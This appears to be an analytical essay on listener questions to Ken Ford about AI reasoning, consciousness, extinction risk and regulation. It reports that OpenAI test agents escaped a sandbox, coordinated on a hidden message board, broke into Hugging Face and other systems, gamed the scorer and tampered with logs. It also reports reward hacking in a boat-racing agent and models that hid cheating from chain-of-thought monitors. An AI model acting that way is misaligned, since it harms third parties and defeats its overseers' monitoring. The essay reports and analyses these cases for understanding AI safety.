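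Independent tools are better for checking a model's answer than a second opinion from a similar model. In *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025), the physicist Stephen Wolfram argues for connecting models to software that can compute an answer or supply detailed knowledge. He is promoting his own company's product, but the principle is sound, since a calculator doesn't share the model's errors. *Sense, Nonsense, and the Hadamard Paradox* argues more broadly that pattern recognition without contact with the world cannot generate its own criteria for truth, and concludes that only embodied cognition provides the necessary grounding. This conclusion seems too strong, because a calculator has no body and can still show that a sum is wrong.

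### Prediction, understanding and the car wash

In August 2026 a listener asked Ford whether models were starting to understand and reason or were just becoming more convincing prediction engines. Both could be true. Models are trained mostly on prediction, and they can become good at it in various ways. For example, the best way to predict the last line of a long calculation is to do the calculation. Later training also rewards models for correct solutions, so "prediction engine" only partly describes current models.

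Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, goes much further in a clip in the University of Manitoba's *What's the Big Idea* (2026), where he says language models understand "in much the same way we do" but are millions of times better at sharing what they learn with each other. Carroll (2023), a physicist, says in *AI Thinks Different* that it is "extremely misleading" to apply words like "intelligence" and "values" to AI without thinking carefully about what they mean there. Ford's comparison with flight is closer to Carroll's position than to Hinton's. But it also undermines the claim that a model can't understand because it only predicts, which resembles the old claim that a machine can't fly because it doesn't flap its wings.

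The car-wash question is a good example of what critics have in mind. As Kernagis and Ford relate the story, someone asked an AI whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to get their car washed, and it recommended walking. That would leave the car at home, and the fact that it has to be at the car wash is too obvious for anyone to state. The AI probably erred because the question looks like many others about short trips, where the usual answer is that walking is healthier and saves fuel. Ford worked on this sort of reasoning decades ago, in his research on the frame problem.

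The model failed to use a fact it almost certainly had, since a chatbot can easily explain that a car wash needs a car. This doesn't mean that it understands nothing about cars. Many people make a similar mistake when psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The story also concerns only one reply from an unnamed model, so it can't show how often models make this mistake, or whether one that reasoned at length before answering would make it. It does give users a reason for caution, since they would probably miss a similar error in a contract.

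However, the strongest evidence for machine reasoning arrived less than a month after Ford's October episode. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). An outside mathematician, Michael Rubinstein, also confirmed the result with computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Claude could not have copied the proof from its training text, because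 nobody had one. Nor could it have succeeded by being "convincing", since fluent prose has no effect on a proof checker. A model that confabulates can still produce reliable mathematics if an independent program rejects its mistakes.

The proof is strong evidence against Ford's older remark that AI products make cars, phones and routers a little smarter. It fits better with his 2015 suggestion that machines might one day outdo human intellect. It partly supports his idea of AI as an amplifier, because Alpöge guided the approach. But Alpöge also said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof doesn't affect Ford's objection to the word "hallucination".

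### Consciousness and politeness

Consciousness is separate from ability. A conscious system has experiences, such as pain or the look of a color, and a mouse can presumably feel pain without being able to prove anything. In July 2025 a listener to STEM-Talk asked about Kevin Roose's claims that AI would soon take over all coding and that people would soon need to discuss rights for sentient AI. METR's results give some support to the claim about coding, but neither those results nor the Riemann proof bears on whether language models are sentient.

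The October 2026 listener asked whether reports of AI systems acting independently, deceiving their developers and contacting philosophers were evidence of consciousness, and what evidence would be enough. None of these behaviors is strong evidence. Software has long acted without step-by-step instructions, and poker programs bluff. An agent with an email account might well write to a philosopher about consciousness, given how much of its training text discusses the subject.

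That training text also makes the most obvious test, asking the model whether it is conscious, unreliable. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed questioning an AI about ideas such as surviving the death of its body, but only if it had never had access to human writing about consciousness. Language models don't meet this condition because they are trained on such writing. Developers could in principle filter it out, though human texts mention feelings almost everywhere.

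Another approach is to examine how the system works. In a 2023 report listed in Carroll's references, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived 14 indicators of consciousness from scientific theories. According to one theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized processes at once, so the researchers look for a similar arrangement in a machine. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their method assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever hardware performs them. Many philosophers reject this assumption, and no experiment has settled the question.

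A third method tests whether a model's statements about itself are accurate. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in 2025 that he had inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models named the concept about a fifth of the time. This is evidence that some self-reports depend on the model's internal activity, but a program could monitor its own states without feeling anything.

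Ford's computational account of mental ability would cover remembering and reasoning but might not cover feeling. So we can't tell from his published work how he would answer the October question, and the notes omit his reply. I think there is a low but not negligible chance that current models are conscious, mainly because nobody has a theory good enough to rule it out.

Kernagis ended the episode by asking why so many people say "please" and "thank you" to chatbots, and whether they should. Habit explains much of it. In the 1990s the psychologist Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people rated a computer's performance more favorably when they entered the rating on that computer than when they entered it on another one. Politeness can matter for the user's own habits and may affect the reply, even if chatbots feel nothing. Nobody knows whether "please" would make any difference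 to a chatbot that did feel something.

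## Extinction warnings, runaway agents and calls to slow down

A machine can be dangerous without feeling anything, and few people who warn about AI base their case on consciousness. Between 2023 and 2026, listeners asked Ford about an open letter, an extinction estimate, a break-in by OpenAI's agents and AI companies' own calls to slow down. The show notes give these questions but not his replies. The best substitutes are his statements from 2004 to 2018 and an undated interview about his work on the National Security Commission on AI, but these don't address the warnings listeners asked about.

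### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before. The signers wanted the laboratories to spend the time writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, and governments to step in if the laboratories refused. According to Kernagis and Ford, the signers warned of an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators could "understand, predict or reliably control". The signers included Musk and Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the milder letter of 2015.

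A listener in STEM-Talk's *Episode 159* (2023) asked whether Ford agreed, and whether laboratories would pause without regulation. The six months had already ended in September, no leading laboratory had paused, and Musk had launched his own AI company.

Ford probably had little sympathy for the letter. His 2015 editorial used the old calls to ban flying machines as an example of overreaction, and in 2018 his institute contrasted his views with Musk's demand for AI laws. But the signers wanted to hold back the largest new models until somebody had checked them, not to ban AI. Aviation regulators routinely do the same without opposing flight. The American authorities, for example, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes. A better objection to the letter is that in 2023 nobody could say what test a model would have to pass before training resumed, whereas inspectors knew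 roughly what a safe airliner looked like.

In August 2026 another listener brought the letter up again. The listener had heard that OpenAI used an earlier ChatGPT to program ChatGPT 5, and asked whether that was a good idea. Engineers have used old compilers to build new ones for decades, but a compiler only translates, while a language model makes choices. The more code a model writes, the less of it people read, and a flaw could pass from one model to its successor without anyone noticing.

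### Why Anthropic builds what it fears

Another listener in August asked how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could keep calling his models dangerous while building more of them and warning governments against rules that would slow innovation.

In an essay quoted in Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*, Amodei called the industry's situation a "trap" and wrote that taking time to build AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with keeping democracies ahead of their authoritarian rivals. His co-founder Jack Clark would also like development to slow down but says international competition is the obstacle, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*.

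The listener's premise about regulation is only partly right. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Anthropic backed a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

His position is consistent but convenient. Every competitor can reason the same way, and together they create the race that each gives as its excuse. The argument also gives a company no reason to stop while a rival is close behind, however dangerous its models become.

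Ford can't easily dismiss this argument, because he has used part of it himself. The host's summary of Eye on A.I.'s *Turning AI from a Tool to a Teammate with Ken Ford* describes him, as a commissioner, talking about freeing AI research from government bureaucracy so that the United States could compete with "nimbler countries such as China". Ford and Amodei seem to agree about the race, but they differ over whether AI is itself a threat.

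### Hubinger's estimate

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making an AI system's goals match what people want), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

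The listener who asked Ford whether to be terrified did not mention that Hubinger, according to Gaydio, called the risk from present models "low". Hubinger was worried about an AI that uses its abilities to build a smarter version of itself, and said this was happening faster than expected. GDN Online notes that he did not explain how such a system would kill everyone.

Some critics saw the post as marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Coxon had denied this in advance, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" (quoted in PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Marketing is a weak explanation anyway, because people with nothing to sell for Anthropic say similar things. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, has put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who long expected AI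 to develop gradually and turn out safe, now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

The 10% figure is still a judgment, not a measurement. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, people with excellent records on ordinary political and economic questions gave a median 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. These forecasters have a better claim to neutrality than Anthropic's staff, but their record on AI is poor. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and two companies' systems did so in July of that year.

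Ford's view that the fear of machines was "semi-humorous" was easier to hold when Musk was its best-known spokesman.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement on July 21 and contributed to a postmortem that Hugging Face published later that month (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI released its full technical report on August 26, the same day an outside investigation was released (Forlini, 2026).

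The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. The report is based on six days the three spent at OpenAI's offices on behalf of the testing group METR.

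In a short post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the test. He writes that they then spent days on ways to trick the scoring program into accepting cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and July 13. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

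OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. They decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also got into an environment belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and an account at another service that OpenAI did not name.

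Accounts of the incident differ in places. The Decoder, relying on OpenAI's first disclosures, wrote that the agents' aim was to steal the test's solutions, while the investigators concluded that it was mostly to get their cheats past the scorer. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) refers to "thousands" of agents, but the investigators count about 1,200. Critics have questioned the investigation's independence because OpenAI set the terms of access and could redact the report. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out.

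A listener asked Ford about the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had called the episode the rise and fall of three secret AI civilizations. "Cheating ring" would be closer, since a civilization has many purposes and these agents were all trying to pass the same exam. But they did accumulate knowledge as a civilization does. Agents could read what others had posted, so a discovery by one was available to hundreds, and together they learned more than any single agent had worked out. Ford, who rejected human roles for robots in 2004, may also have disliked Patel's word.

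### Harm without human motives

Ford and the people who issue these warnings disagree most about machines' motives. He has argued that the dangerous machines of fiction are "too human" and that nobody was trying to build a reasoning machine with human traits. His argument is a good reason to worry less if AI can be dangerous only when it has something like ambition or resentment.

The Hugging Face agents probably needed neither. Developers train such models partly by rewarding them for measured results, which strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward, whether or not the developers intended it. Breaking into another company's computers can be a way for a model trained like this to get a high score. The AI researcher Connor Leahy argued more generally on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he expects machines much smarter than people, pursuing some goal, to turn out badly by default, and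 not because "the AI hates us".

A much simpler program had shown the same thing before Ford gave his 2018 lectures. In 2016 Clark and Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described an agent trained to play a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent circled indefinitely in a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race but scored about 20% more than human players. It had learned by trial and error, without any human text, so it was very unlikely to have picked up human vices.

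Ford's account of autonomy doesn't cover the case of OpenAI's agents, which kept the goal they had been given but chose means that nobody wanted. In his 2017 example, a self-driving car does as it is told, while a truly autonomous car chooses its own goal.

He could reply that people made every important mistake. They gave the agents hacking tools, left them running and overlooked an alert. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, makes a similar argument in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, a response to Hubinger. He says the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, agents that run for days with dangerous tools and no guardrails or supervision, and his remedy is to stop building them. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent. He also notes that OpenAI searched tens of millions of records from ordinary coding agents and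 found no high-severity incident.

Newport is right that the conditions mattered. But he claims that companies could drop long-running agents and lose almost no revenue. That is hard to believe, since customers pay for agents because they can finish long jobs alone. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Newport's doubts about what language models can do looked weaker by November, after the Riemann proof.

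To exterminate humanity, an AI would have to do far more than cheat on a test. It would have to keep control of computers and money for a long time while people tried to shut it down. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of human control. At least one of the Hugging Face agents called the activity malicious and refused to take part, which suggests that training can produce restraint as well as cheating. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. A more capable group of agents might have hidden the message board better.

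### What "less monitorable" means

Investigators could reconstruct the incident largely because the agents wrote so much down. For the same reason, a listener's question about GPT-6 Astra matters. The listener had read that OpenAI's new model was harder to monitor than its predecessors, and asked whether people were supervising it less or understanding it less.

Models that reason at length write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or a second model can read these steps and look for signs of trouble. A model is less monitorable if its steps reveal less about what it will do, even if the company reads every word. This can happen because a stronger model can do more of a task without writing anything down, or because training has changed what it writes.

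In 2025, OpenAI researchers measured how useful these written steps were for monitoring a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A monitor with access to the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one with access only to its actions caught 60%. When the researchers then trained the model with a penalty for reasoning that the monitor flagged, it continued to cheat, but its reasoning no longer mentioned the cheating.

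A model that is harder to monitor may behave just as well, but its developers have less evidence that it does. The Hugging Face investigators faced a version of this problem. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Ford's 2004 plan for robots that report back to people also depends on honest reports.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

Detrow and Kurtzleben (2026) reported on NPR, in *A roundtable on the rapid acceleration of AI*, that AI companies had announced over the weekend of September 12 that they wanted to slow down. Several of the companies had recently disclosed security incidents. According to the listener who raised the matter with Ford, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei both said that the risks were advancing faster than the ability to control them. Neither man had signed the 2023 letter, and Altman had complained at the time that it lacked technical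 detail about where a pause was needed.

The listener suspected that the companies were citing danger to hide diminishing returns. METR's measurements show that models were still improving, but the suspicion is reasonable, because if progress had stopped, an agreed slowdown would have hidden this and saved each company billions of dollars.

Other self-interested explanations are more plausible. A slowdown could protect the companies already in front, and strict rules tend to burden small competitors more than large ones. These motives don't make the warnings false, since a company can profit from a real danger. A company's conduct is better evidence of sincerity than its statements, and Anthropic's record was mixed. In the same month, Gaydio relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had declined to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release.

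For that reason, a slowdown that companies police themselves isn't worth much. An AI ethics expert at the University of St. Thomas argued for an independent regulator in MPR News' *St. Thomas AI ethics expert* (2026). Ford's optimism depends on people choosing well, and a verified slowdown would be one way to do that.

### Regulation, liability and open weights

In October, a listener asked what Ford would do as an "AI Czar" who had broad powers to regulate and could not decline the job. His answer runs more than eight minutes and is available only in the recording. His earlier remark that AI is "a field, not a thing" suggests that he might leave AI in cars to car regulators and medical software to medical regulators. Those agencies know what goes wrong in their industries, which is an advantage. But this approach would not have helped with the Hugging Face incident, because the agents did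 their damage during an internal test, before there was a product to regulate.

Ford's answers on liability and legal personhood are also available only as audio. Section 230 probably doesn't cover most of what a chatbot writes, because a chatbot composes its own sentences instead of hosting other people's. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it shouldn't cover such output. The law is harder to apply when a chatbot accurately repeats a libel from a website.

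Legal personhood for AI agents could make it harder for victims to get compensation. Courts treat a corporation as a person partly because it has assets that a victim can claim. If OpenAI's agents were legal persons, Hugging Face could sue all 1,200 of them, but they would have no money to pay damages. In 2018, after the European Parliament had floated the idea of "electronic persons", more than 150 experts warned that manufacturers would use it to escape responsibility.

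Listeners also asked Ford about the Chinese open-weight models GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. The question about Kimi K3 cited Gary Marcus, who expected the model's combination of power and open weights to have immense implications. Such models are cheap and researchers can study them closely, but users can remove their safety training. The claim that GLM 5.2 nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos on some security tests may be true, but Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity overall. American companies could pause alone for roughly that long before losing their lead. They might have somewhat longer if Chinese developers depend on distilling American models, because those developers would have nothing newer to copy.

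Ford's most direct influence on policy came through the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI). The commission dates from 2018 and published its final report in spring 2021, according to Brookings' *A National Strategy for AI Innovation* (2021). Its 15 members included Eric Horvitz, who signed the 2015 letter, and executives from Amazon and Oracle. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) called for more research money, faster adoption of AI by the Pentagon, a larger skilled workforce and work on "ethical and responsible AI". The commission's members worried mainly about falling behind China.

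In STEM-Talk's *Episode 171* (August 2024), a listener asked how well the government had carried out the commission's advice, and Ford answered in under two minutes. The government's record is decent. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in April 2023, a speaker praised the commission's recommendations, "many of which we have enacted". Congress subsidized chip factories in 2022, but with a 25% tax credit rather than the 40% the commission wanted. It never created the academy that the commission proposed to train government technologists. The commission also wanted the United States to seek commitments from Russia and China that only people would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that principle in November 2024.
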